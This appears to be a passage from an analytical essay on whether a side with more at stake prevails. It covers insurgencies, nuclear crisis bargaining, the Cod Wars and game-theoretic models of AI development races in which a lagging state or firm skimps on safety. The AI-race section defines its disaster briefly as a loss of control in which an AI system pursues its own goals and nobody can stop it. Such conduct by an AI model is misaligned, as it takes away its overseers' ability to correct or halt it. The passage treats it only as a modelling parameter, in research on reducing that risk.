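Many weak sides that won also had powerful foreign backers. Jeffrey Record argues in *Beating Goliath* (2007) that insurgents have rarely won without foreign help, however determined they were. North Vietnam depended on weapons and supplies from the Soviet Union and China. In the Greek civil war of the 1940s, the Communist rebellion collapsed after Yugoslavia stopped aiding it and closed the border.

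Outside support helps explain how the Vietnam War ended. North and South Vietnam had similar stakes and both relied on outside help, but Congress reduced supplies to the South while the North's allies kept sending theirs.

Arreguín-Toft checked whether foreign support could explain his results. Among weak sides that received no support, those in wars where the two sides used different strategic approaches were still three times as likely to win as those in wars where the approaches matched. This shows that the link between strategy and victory does not depend on foreign support, though not that a high stake can replace such support.

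A determined side with no resources is in the same position as the contestant that was willing to keep spending but had run out of budget. Outside help lets it act on its high stake, so aid and stakes may work together. A foreign government is also more likely to support insurgents who have already shown that they won't give up, so aid can be partly a result of resolve. In most historical cases, it would be very difficult to measure their separate effects.

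### Institutions at home

In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom attributes these defeats to politics within the stronger state. He argues that democracies could often win if they used enough brutality, but that educated middle-class citizens won't accept either the brutality or the casualties that come with fighting less brutally. An authoritarian government with the same small stake might keep fighting.

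Mack's examples partly support this. France, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States all gave up wars of this kind, while the Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. But both countries bordered the Soviet Union and belonged to its alliance, so Moscow probably had more at stake there than France had in Indochina. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the form of government from the effect of the size of the stake.

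Portugal, then a dictatorship, is a better test. In the early 1970s it was still fighting to keep Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, after richer democracies had given up their colonies. Mack argued that a long limited war divides any government, since even dictators have to choose between uses for money and men. Before the outcome was known, he pointed to a split within the Portuguese elite between those who wanted to keep the empire and younger officials who wanted closer ties with Western Europe. In spring 1974, army officers overthrew the regime, and the new government soon dropped the claim that the colonies were part of the Portuguese nation.

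The Portuguese dictatorship did hold on longer than the democracies, so institutions probably affect how quickly the burden of war at home turns into pressure to leave. The Soviet Union also withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989, after almost ten years of war, even though it didn't face a free press for most of that time. A lack of democracy seems to delay that pressure rather than prevent it.

### Afghanistan

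The last American transport plane left Kabul on August 30, 2021. *Are We at War?* calls the withdrawal a defeat after a 20-year war for limited political aims. The war broadly fits both Sullivan's and Mack's explanations. In 2001, the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power by force within about two months. They then spent two decades trying to establish a government that could survive without foreign troops.

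The length of the war in Afghanistan is harder to reconcile with the idea that strong states lose because they tire quickly. The United States stayed for twenty years, as long as Ho Chi Minh had said he was prepared to fight. It could do so partly because relatively few Americans died. About 2,400 service members were lost, all of them volunteers, which is roughly a twentieth of the number killed in action in Vietnam. In the endurance model, a side with a small stake can last a long time if it also loses little by fighting on, and this seems to have happened here.

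The war in Afghanistan, like the war in Vietnam, ended with the collapse of a local ally that had at least as much to lose as its enemy. Tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers and police had died fighting the Taliban, but in August 2021 many units surrendered or went home without a fight, and the government fell two weeks before the last American plane left. Corruption and the loss of American air support and maintenance crews had weakened the army, but expectations also mattered. A soldier who believes his side is about to lose has little reason to keep risking his life for it, however much he fears the other side's victory. The endurance model has a similar equilibrium, in which a side that is sure its rival will never quit gives up at once, whatever its own stake.

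### Ukraine

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it had about three and a half times Ukraine's population and more than four times as many active troops. Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by its troops and halves the stronger side's total. This gives a ratio of about 8 to 1, well above his threshold for an unequal war. Both sides fought mainly with regular armies, and his theory predicts that the stronger side will win such a war quickly and decisively. Instead, Russia failed to take Kyiv in the first weeks, and the fighting went on for years.

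A difference in stakes is a natural explanation for why strong states lose wars to weak ones. Ukrainians were fighting for the existence of their state, while Russia could have withdrawn and survived as a state. In this case, the difference was visible before the fighting began, so nobody has to infer it from the outcome.

But Ukraine also received very large amounts of weapons, money and intelligence from the United States and Europe, and Russia planned the invasion badly. The stronger side may also care a great deal about winning. Russia's leaders described the war as vital to their country's security and accepted far greater losses than those that drove the United States out of Vietnam. Even if an invading state would survive a withdrawal, its rulers may have tied their own survival to winning.

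## Do stakes decide who backs down in a crisis?

Most disputes between states end before a war begins, often because one side gives way to a threat. A side with more at stake should be willing to accept a greater risk of war rather than give way. But its rival may have less to fear from war, or may misjudge how much the other side cares.

### Competing in risk

A nuclear-armed state can hardly threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because the war would destroy it too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that it can still threaten to make such a war more likely. It can put forces on alert or send ships into a blockade, and accept that events may get out of control. He compared this with two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge, where the ground is loose. He called this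 kind of brinkmanship a competition in risk-taking.

Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategist at RAND, worked out how much risk a side should accept. Call the value of victory W, the value of yielding L and the value of disaster D. If a side that stands firm faces a chance r of disaster and otherwise wins, it does better to stand firm when

(1 − r) × W + r × D > L,

which is true as long as r is below

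critical risk = (W − L) / (W − D).

A side's critical risk is its stake divided by the sum of that stake and the further loss that disaster would add to defeat. This is what Powell means by resolve.

| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of victory | 20 | 80 |
| Value of yielding | 0 | 0 |
| Value of disaster | −80 | −120 |
| Critical risk | 20/100 = 20% | 80/200 = 40% |

In this example, disaster would hurt the small state one and a half times as much as the large one, but the small state has four times as much at stake, so it will accept twice the risk. It is the more resolute side whenever its stake is more than one and a half times its rival's. If both states know these numbers, the small state can threaten a step that carries a 30% risk of disaster, and the large state will give way.

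In a crisis, unlike in a single lottery contest, it matters whether a stake comes from the value of victory or the cost of defeat. If victory becomes worth another 20 to the small state, its critical risk rises to 45%. If yielding becomes worse by 20 instead, its critical risk rises to 50%, because the gap between yielding and war is smaller. A state for which yielding would be as bad as war will run any risk. *Coercion, Survival, and War* gives this as one reason threats against weak states fail. The stronger state sometimes demands so much that complying would endanger the target's survival.

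The formula treats a crisis as a single gamble. In practice the risk builds up in steps, and a state that has survived one step can decide again whether to take the next. Brinkmanship is then a contest of endurance in which each side takes on risk instead of spending money, so the same difficulty arises. A state that is sure its rival will never yield does best to yield at once, even if it cares more. In Powell's models from the 1980s, neither side knows the other's resolve, and the more resolute side sometimes backs down first.

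Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, nevertheless find that across a broad range of such "contests of nerves", more resolved actors take greater risks and do better. They also consider contests in which states use limited force that changes both the risk of escalation and the political result. In these, a more resolved state may compete harder below the nuclear level and run less risk of nuclear war, so an observer who judged its resolve by risk-taking alone would underestimate it.

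### Does a larger arsenal help?

In Kroenig's theory, nuclear superiority shifts the balance of resolve by making disaster less harmful to the superior state. A state with many more warheads might destroy some of its enemy's weapons before they could be used, and so expect to suffer less in a war. If the large state's further loss from disaster fell from 80 to 20, its critical risk would rise from 20% to 50%, above the small state's 40%, even though its stake had not changed.

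Kroenig studied 52 observations of pairs of nuclear states in crises between 1945 and 2001. The state with the larger arsenal won 54% of the time, and the state with the smaller one about 15%. The link between arsenal size and winning held when he controlled for conventional military strength. He found only some support for the idea that political stakes affect the outcome. He used distance as a rough measure of stakes, assuming that states care more about crises close to home.

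The sample is smaller than it looks, because each pair appears twice, once from each side, and all the pairs come from 20 crises. Nuclear superiority also tends to come with other advantages. When the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962, the United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal, but it also had overwhelming conventional forces nearby, and the missiles were about 90 miles from Florida. The result is also open to argument, since Washington promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey.

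In the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion from more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for threats by other states. After adjusting for other differences, they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. They argue that a threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at both, because using them to take a province would ruin it and turn most of the world against the attacker.

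These findings can both be right because they concern different questions. Kroenig compared larger and smaller arsenals and counted any crisis a state won, including those where it was defending what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states with and without nuclear weapons and counted only demands that the other side change something. A large arsenal might help a state hold its ground without helping it force concessions.

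Even the first of these benefits is uncertain. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, re-examines Kroenig's question and, as its title suggests, puts more weight on whether an arsenal would survive an attack than on its size. If the smaller arsenal could still destroy the other side's cities, that side's extra warheads would do little to limit the damage. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers one reason why some studies have found no effect, others a limited effect and others a substantial one. Only some nuclear crises are competitions in risk-taking. In others, leaders can control escalation fairly well, or one side has a strong reason to strike first. With so few cases, a study's result depends heavily on which ones researchers include and how they code them.

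The evidence is mildly encouraging for a weaker state that cares more about the outcome. Its rival's nuclear weapons do little to help the rival take things from it, though they may make the rival harder to dislodge.

### Why weak states resist threats

Nuclear crises are rare, so the political scientist Zeev Maoz studied a broader set of 827 disputes short of war, from 1816 to 1976, in which a government openly threatened, displayed or used force. The state that started a dispute won about four times as often as its target, whatever their relative strength. Maoz examined 164 of these disputes more closely and concluded that initiators win because they are more motivated. His 1983 article *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes* likewise found that resolve predicted outcomes better than capabilities did.

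This is some of the best-known evidence that will matters more than strength, but states choose which disputes to start, and they presumably prefer those they expect to win. Maoz also found that initiators tended to be dissatisfied states whose relative military strength had recently grown. Some of what looks like motivation could therefore be confidence in new weapons or good timing.

It is also hard to reconcile with the poor record of explicit threats. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) describes the 210 cases used in the nuclear study. A case counts only if one state demanded that another change the status quo in some material way and threatened force if it refused. Schelling called this compelling, as opposed to deterring, which uses a threat to keep things as they are. Sechser leaves out cases in which the challenger had already seized what it wanted. That may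 explain much of the contrast with Maoz, because a state that seizes an island and dares its neighbour to take it back doesn't need the neighbour's cooperation.

States that use threats to demand concessions usually target much weaker opponents, which makes it more surprising when the threats fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains these failures by the weaker state's concern for its reputation. Suppose a small state values a border district at 10, but expects that if it gives up the district, its neighbour will make two more demands of the same size. It then has 30 at stake. The neighbour could still reach a peaceful settlement by asking for less or paying compensation, if it knew how much the small state feared the later demands. Sechser argues that powerful challengers are especially likely to underestimate this fear, so they ask for too much and offer too little.

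The Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939 fits this account. Moscow wanted a naval base on the Finnish coast and a border further from Leningrad, and offered a larger area of land further north in exchange. The Finns suspected that more demands would come, and refused. They lost the war that followed and gave up more land than Moscow had first asked for, but kept their independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

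Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that a threat has to come with a believable promise of restraint, because a target gains nothing by complying if it expects to be punished or pressed again anyway. Strength makes the threat more believable but can make the promise less so. Part of the weaker side's extra stake in such disputes therefore comes from the imbalance of power.

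### The Cod Wars

Between 1958 and 1976, Iceland pushed British trawlers out of the waters around it in three disputes known as the Cod Wars. Britain had about 250 times Iceland's population and one of the world's largest navies. Iceland had no army and a coast guard of a few patrol ships.

| Dispute | Iceland's new fishing limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | 12 nautical miles | Britain accepted the limit after a short transition |
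| 1972–73 | 50 nautical miles | Britain accepted a smaller catch for two years |
| 1975–76 | 200 nautical miles | Britain kept an average of 24 trawlers a day in the zone for six months, then left |

In the second and third disputes, the Icelandic patrol ships towed a cutting device across the cables that held the trawlers' nets. A trawler that lost its net lost its catch and equipment worth several thousand pounds. Britain sent frigates to protect the trawlers, and British and Icelandic ships rammed each other dozens of times. The only person whose death is usually attributed to the conflict was an Icelandic engineer, electrocuted while repairing damage from a collision.

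The stakes were visibly unequal before the disputes began. Fish made up roughly three-quarters of Iceland's exports in the 1970s and more than that in the 1950s. The Icelandic fishing grounds mattered a great deal to Hull, Grimsby and Fleetwood, but very little to Britain's national economy. Iceland had also shown that it would accept economic losses to get its way. When it extended its fishing limit to four miles in 1952, the British industry shut Icelandic fish out of British ports, one of Iceland's main markets. Iceland kept the limit and sold fish to the Soviet Union.

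But Iceland also had bargaining power that few small states have, because the American base at Keflavík, near Reykjavík, helped NATO track Soviet submarines on their way into the Atlantic. The government that took office in 1971 had promised to send the American forces home, and during the disputes Icelandic politicians raised the possibility of leaving the alliance.

The timing of Britain's concessions suggests that this leverage mattered. In September 1973, Iceland threatened to break off diplomatic relations, and NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, flew in to mediate. Britain withdrew its warships in early October, and the two governments reached a deal in November. In February 1976, Iceland did break off relations, and the two governments settled within four months, again after pressure from allies. Months of net-cutting alone had not produced an agreement.

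In terms of critical risk, the base made disaster worse for Britain, because a full breach over cod might lose the alliance Keflavík. A breach would also have hurt Iceland, which had no other protection and earned foreign currency from the base. Iceland's threat to close it was believable largely because the country cared so much about fish. The stake and the leverage worked together, so a country that depended just as heavily on fishing but had no base might have done worse.

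Ecuador offers a rough comparison with Iceland. It claimed a 200-mile limit and in 1971 seized dozens of American tuna boats. Its main export was bananas, and it had no NATO base to close. The United States suspended arms sales to Ecuador but sent no warships, and it reimbursed the boats' owners for their fines. Ecuador kept its claim. A small coastal state could evidently hold out against a great power over fish without Iceland's leverage or its dependence on fishing.

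Britain's unwillingness to sink an ally's ships also helped Iceland, because it made most of Britain's naval strength useless, and thin-hulled frigates were badly suited to ramming. The gap between the forces each side was prepared to use was therefore much smaller than the gap between their navies. Changes in international law helped Iceland too. The International Court of Justice ruled against its 50-mile limit in 1974, but by 1976 many governments, including Britain's, were preparing to claim 200 miles for themselves. Britain was defending a right that it was about to deny to others, which must have lowered its stake in the last dispute.

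The Cod Wars are a good example of a weaker state with more at stake prevailing. It is hard to explain why Iceland persisted without considering its greater stake, but Britain's retreat is easier to explain by the NATO base in Iceland, the limits on force and the change in the law of the sea.

### Judging resolve in advance

Fish exports are an unusually clear sign of what a side has at stake. In most crises, researchers have to estimate resolve from less direct evidence and without looking at who won.

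In experiments with members of the public, Kertzer varied the situation in a hypothetical military intervention and separately measured traits such as patience and self-control, using questions unrelated to foreign policy. He then applied the same approach to military interventions by great powers from 1946 to 2003, measuring each power's situation and disposition separately. According to slides from his talk, published by NSI, resolve measured this way helps explain outcomes, and traits are especially important. The separate measurements answer the charge of circularity, but the importance of traits makes resolve harder to predict from stakes alone.

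The rival's beliefs about a country's resolve also matter. Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo showed people descriptions of two countries in a dispute, with the details varied at random, and asked which was more likely to stand firm. People relied mainly on capabilities, stakes, past behaviour and signals such as mobilizing troops. They also thought democracies were less resolute than dictatorships. The answers were very similar when the researchers repeated the exercise with 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament, most of whom had served on its foreign affairs and defence committee.

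Observers thus see high stakes as a sign of resolve, but they also see military strength as one. So weakness makes a state look less resolved to its rival, even if it is the more resolved of the two, and it may have to accept some loss or risk to correct that impression.

### The crises that never happen

Even a perfect measure of stakes could mislead a researcher who looked only at crises. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in the 1990s that states consider visible stakes before deciding whether to challenge another state. Few will challenge a state that obviously cares a lot about the issue, and those that do are likely to be unusually determined themselves.

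Suppose 100 states are considering a challenge to a defender with a high known stake, and another 100 to a defender with a low one. In each group, 30 are very determined and 70 moderately so. The defender with the high stake would hold firm against half of the very determined challengers and almost all of the moderate ones, so the moderate ones do not challenge it. The defender with the low stake would hold firm against only 20% of the very determined challengers and 70% of the moderate ones, so all 100 challenge it.

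| | High known stake | Low known stake |
|---|---|---|
| Crises | 30 | 100 |
| Crises in which the defender holds firm | 15 (50%) | 55 (55%) |
| Cases in which the defender keeps what it has | 85 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

A high stake helps a defender against every kind of challenger, and most of the benefit comes from the 70 challenges that nobody makes. A researcher who studied only the 130 crises would miss that benefit and conclude that a high stake slightly weakens a defender. This selection effect could partly explain Kroenig's weak result for political stakes and the failure of many threats against weak states. If a strong state can get its way with a hint whenever its target cares little, it will make most of its explicit threats against targets that care a lot.

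Kroenig tried to correct for selection statistically, as did Sechser and Fuhrmann. Such corrections have to assume that some factor makes a crisis more likely without also affecting who wins it, and it is hard to think of one that clearly does. Governments' private records could also help, because they sometimes show a leader considering a challenge and deciding against it. If a historian found many such decisions in which the leader gave the other side's stake as the reason, that would be better evidence that stakes matter than another count of crises.

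## What do models of an AI race predict for a laggard with more to lose?

In most models of a race to build very powerful AI, a side can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and a disaster would harm both sides. A laggard with a lot at stake may therefore take more risks instead of spending more. This matters most for a laggard that has run out of money, chips or engineers, because it can still skip a safety test.

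A disaster would harm both sides in an AI race, as it would in a nuclear crisis. But a state in a nuclear crisis raises the risk of disaster to frighten its rival, whereas the risk in an AI race is a by-product of moving faster, which helps a side even if its rival never notices the risk.

The finish line in these models is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work people do, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would do it far better than people. The disaster is usually a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it.

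### How a laggard's stake limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of this trade-off. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

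A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. Enmity is therefore the team's stake, or how much more it values winning than losing if no disaster occurs.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can win by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. Its expected payoff is then about s − 0.2, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s × e is more than 0.2, so the highest safety level at which the leader can still win is

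leader's safety = lead / laggard's enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the leader's own enmity plays no part in this calculation. If the laggard's enmity is 0.4, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.5. If it is 0.8, the leader can afford only 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The leader wins in both cases, so the laggard's higher stake makes the race more dangerous without helping the laggard to win it.

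Knowing the gap can also make the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees its rival close behind has to hurry. Suppose the capabilities of two teams are random numbers between 0 and 1 and their enmity is 1. The average risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 67% if both teams know both.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, the race in their model is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

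### When the laggard takes the gamble

In the model with public capabilities, the laggard never wins, so all the danger comes from the leader rushing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) consider when states would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard that is not very capable, or whose relations with the leader are only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, while a more capable laggard facing a very hostile leader skimps on safety.

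A simple calculation shows why both capability and hostility matter. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys a system it doesn't fully understand, it has a 5% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster; otherwise, the leader wins. Victory is again worth 1 and disaster 0.

With a stake of 0.5, a 5% chance of winning adds 0.025 to the laggard's expected payoff. Defeat would leave it with 0.5, so a 10% risk of disaster subtracts 0.05, and it does better to wait. With a stake of 0.8, the same chance of winning adds 0.04. Defeat would leave it with only 0.2, so the risk of disaster subtracts only 0.02, and the laggard gambles. But if its chance of winning were 1%, that chance would add only 0.008, and the laggard would hold back even with the higher stake.

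Stafford and colleagues conclude that when hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it then has better prospects without taking the gamble. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, catching up always raises the risk, because a smaller lead leaves the leader less room for safety. Both effects could occur in the same race, and the models do not show which would be larger.

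Making the technology safer can also raise the overall risk. If safety research cut the risk of disaster in the example from 10% to 3%, the laggard with a stake of 0.5 would start to gamble, and the overall risk would rise from zero to 3%. Stafford and colleagues find that this response, known as risk compensation, can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

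### When only the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards ASI or pause. A state that pauses halts temporarily to make development as safe as possible, but it can still win. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its ASI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

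A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if either loses control. W is the winner's advantage, which is the same thing as the stake. A state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [own safety − (1 − own safety) × C] + chance of losing × [rival's safety × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's safety) × C].

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)), where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much speed as it gives up in safety.

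The worked example below applies these formulas with a gap of 0.2, a σ of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.85 for a state that races. If both race or both pause, the leader has a 73% chance of winning. If only the laggard races, it gains 0.15 (1 − 0.85), which reduces the effective gap to 0.05 and raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%.

Suppose W is 1 for both states, so a safe defeat is worth nothing, and C is also 1. The table gives the leader's payoff first and the laggard's second.

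| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| Leader races | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

The laggard does better by racing, and the leader by pausing, whatever the other side does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning by 17 percentage points, but the risk of disaster is 6.6%, compared with 15% if both race.

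Roussel and colleagues always give both states the same W. But their thresholds depend on each state's own payoffs, so the example is easy to extend to unequal stakes. The table shows how the outcome depends on C.

| Leader's W | Laggard's W | Both race | Only the laggard races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C below 0.70 | 0.70 to 1.57 | never | above 1.57 |
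| 1 | 0.5 | below 0.29 | never | 0.29 to 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | never | below 1.57 | never | above 1.57 |

In the second row, the laggard has less at stake, perhaps because it expects to share in the benefits of the leader's ASI. It stops racing against a cautious leader once C passes 0.29. At that point the leader would still race if the laggard did, so there is no value of C at which only the laggard races.

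In the last row, the laggard has twice as much at stake as the leader. The leader now pauses however little it fears losing control, and the laggard races alone at any C below 1.57. Where C is below 0.70, the laggard's chance of winning is 44%, compared with 27% when the stakes were equal. A difference in stakes therefore helps the laggard, but the laggard would become the favourite only if cutting safety increased its speed by more than the gap.

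### A high stake or little fear of disaster

All the thresholds in this example apply to one number for each state, W / (1 + C), which is the critical risk from Ellsberg's analysis of crises. The laggard races against a pausing leader if its critical risk is above 39%. The leader joins a racing laggard only if its own critical risk is above 59%.

Two states with the same stake and the same fear of disaster may therefore behave differently because one is behind. If both have a critical risk of 50%, only the laggard races, but this would not be evidence that it cared more about winning.

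A laggard may also race because it is less afraid of losing control. Its critical risk is 50% if W and C are both 1, and also if W is 0.6 and C is 0.2. With the second pair of values, the laggard has less at stake but behaves in the same way because it thinks a disaster would be less bad. One has to rule out this explanation before inferring a high stake from risk-taking, just as one has to rule out a low cost of effort before inferring a high stake from heavy spending.

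In this model, being further behind does not discourage the laggard from racing. If the gap is 0.6 and W is 1, racing raises its chance of winning from 4.7% to 9.5%, and it races at any C below 2.35. Racing carries little risk for the laggard because only the winner's safety matters, so a laggard that neglects safety and loses does no harm. In the earlier calculation, the laggard could cause a disaster without winning, so a weak laggard had more reason to hold back. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses the race might still build its own ASI later.

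If W and C are both 1 and the laggard closes the gap, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. The risk of disaster, which was 6.6% when only the laggard raced, could fall to zero if both pause or rise to 15% if both race.

### Models with equal stakes

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, models two identical countries that each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B, so the stake is A − B. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

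The countries have equal chances if they make the same choice. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both will accelerate whatever they expect the other to do if

(½ − x) × (A − B) > c.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to do so.

The report lists unequal payoffs as a topic for future work, but a small change to the example shows that one country with a high stake can be enough to start a race. Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, and c is 40. The improvement is worth 20 to a country with a stake of 100, so it would rather not accelerate. It is worth 60 to a country with a stake of 300, so that country accelerates. The first country then accelerates too, because it loses the 40 either way and can raise its chance from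 30% back to 50%.

The cautious country joins the race because one reckless competitor has already created all the danger. In the Roussel example, the leader could reduce the danger by pausing, since a disaster was impossible if it won. Whether the side that cares less joins the race therefore depends on how much its restraint would reduce the danger.

A high stake matters less when AGI is far away. In a repeated version of the game, countries also earn something in each round before AGI arrives. Suppose the country with a stake of 300 has to commit to one pace and expects its rival to keep to the baseline. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the country will also keep to the baseline if that earns it at least 2.2 more per round than accelerating. When the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 20 more per round.

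Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race already under way between two equal competitors. A catastrophe harms both equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when either compares deploying first with deploying second. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter them, and they may deploy even when the expected result is negative. This reasoning is weaker if the leader is visibly more careful than the laggard, because the laggard then adds to the danger by overtaking the leader.

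*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies may also race when achieving AGI has a negative expected value, depending on market structure.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms with identical payoff functions, and note that the model may also apply to states. Both firms advance at the same speed. The risk of a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, rises as the leader's technology improves. If a firm's rival has stopped, the firm continues only while further progress raises its profits at a faster percentage rate than it adds to the risk of disaster.

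Because the stopping point depends on percentage gains and losses, a firm that earned three times as much at every stage would stop at the same point. Its gain from further progress and its loss in a disaster would both be three times as large. A laggard that values everything more, including its own survival, therefore has no extra reason to take risks. It takes more risks if the value of being ahead rises relative to what a disaster would destroy.

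If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. If they find out late, they may race until a disaster happens, and even with fairly good monitoring each wants to stop second. But in the model neither firm starts behind, and a firm that stops can't start again, so it can't show whether a laggard with more at stake would take longer to stop.

### When the winner inherits the lead

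A large gap between the two sides usually reduces effort in a single lottery contest, but it can increase effort if the winner also gains an advantage in the next contest. Mehlum and Moene (2005) use this in *Fighting against the odds* to explain why rebels fight strong governments for so long. A government has an army and police that make fighting easier, and the rebels would take over both if they won.

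The two groups fight a lottery contest in each period. The winner receives a fixed income for that period and starts the next one with the cheaper way of fighting. If G is the income, δ is how much a group values next year's income relative to this year's, and ρ is the incumbent's chance of winning, the full prize is

G / (1 − δ × (2ρ − 1)).

The table uses an income of 100 and a δ of 0.8. The cost gap is the challenger's cost per unit of fighting divided by its opponent's.

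| Cost gap | Incumbent's chance | Full prize | Each side spends | Each would spend if the winner did not inherit the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 167 | 31.3 | 18.8 |
| 9 | 90% | 278 | 25 | 9 |

With a threefold cost gap, the challenger spends more than it would in an equal contest, because the stronger position is worth more to capture. As the gap widens further, the challenger's poor chance of winning outweighs the larger prize, and its spending falls. If the gap widens because the incumbent's costs fall, total fighting still increases, but most of the increase comes from the incumbent.

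An AI race could have this structure if the best current models help to build the next ones. A laggard that overtook the leader would gain an advantage in every later round, so the leader's head start would be part of what the laggard stood to win. But the leader has just as much at stake, so the laggard's chance of winning does not improve. The argument also applies only to advantages that pass to the winner. If a country leads because of its chip factories and universities, a rival does not acquire them by building the next AI system first.

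### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants for races of at least five rounds. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The more often they chose unsafe development, the greater their risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

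Participants took no more care when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, especially right after their opponent had done so.

The researchers found the effect of falling behind in an exploratory analysis, after their original hypotheses had failed, and the result is fragile. When both participants had played safe in the previous round, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for participants' first choices. When a participant had just played unsafe and the opponent had played safe, being further ahead was estimated to make another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

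The experiment also differs from an AI race because one participant's setback did not harm the other. A participant who stayed behind could not suffer the setback, so unsafe play was less risky for somebody who expected to lose. Both participants had the same amount at stake, so any effect of being behind was separate from the effect of having more at stake. An experimenter could test the two together by giving the participant who was behind a larger prize and making a setback hurt both participants.

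### Spending a lead on safety

A leader might hope to use its head start to slow down and make its AI safer. How far it can do so depends on the laggard's stake as well as the size of the lead. In the formula lead / enmity, doubling the laggard's stake cancels out doubling the lead.

How the leader extends its lead therefore matters. Suppose it increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by cutting off the laggard's chip supply, and the laggard's enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8 because it now sees the leader as more hostile. The safety level the leader can maintain then falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

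The leader may still benefit from slowing down when the laggard does not. In the Roussel example with W and C both equal to 1, the leader did better by pausing, even though the laggard raced and came close to an even chance of winning. The leader's caution also gives the laggard more reason to be careful. With W at 1, the laggard races against a racing leader at any C below 3.63, but against a pausing leader only if C is below 1.57. Similarly, participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to switch to safe development if their opponent had just played safe.

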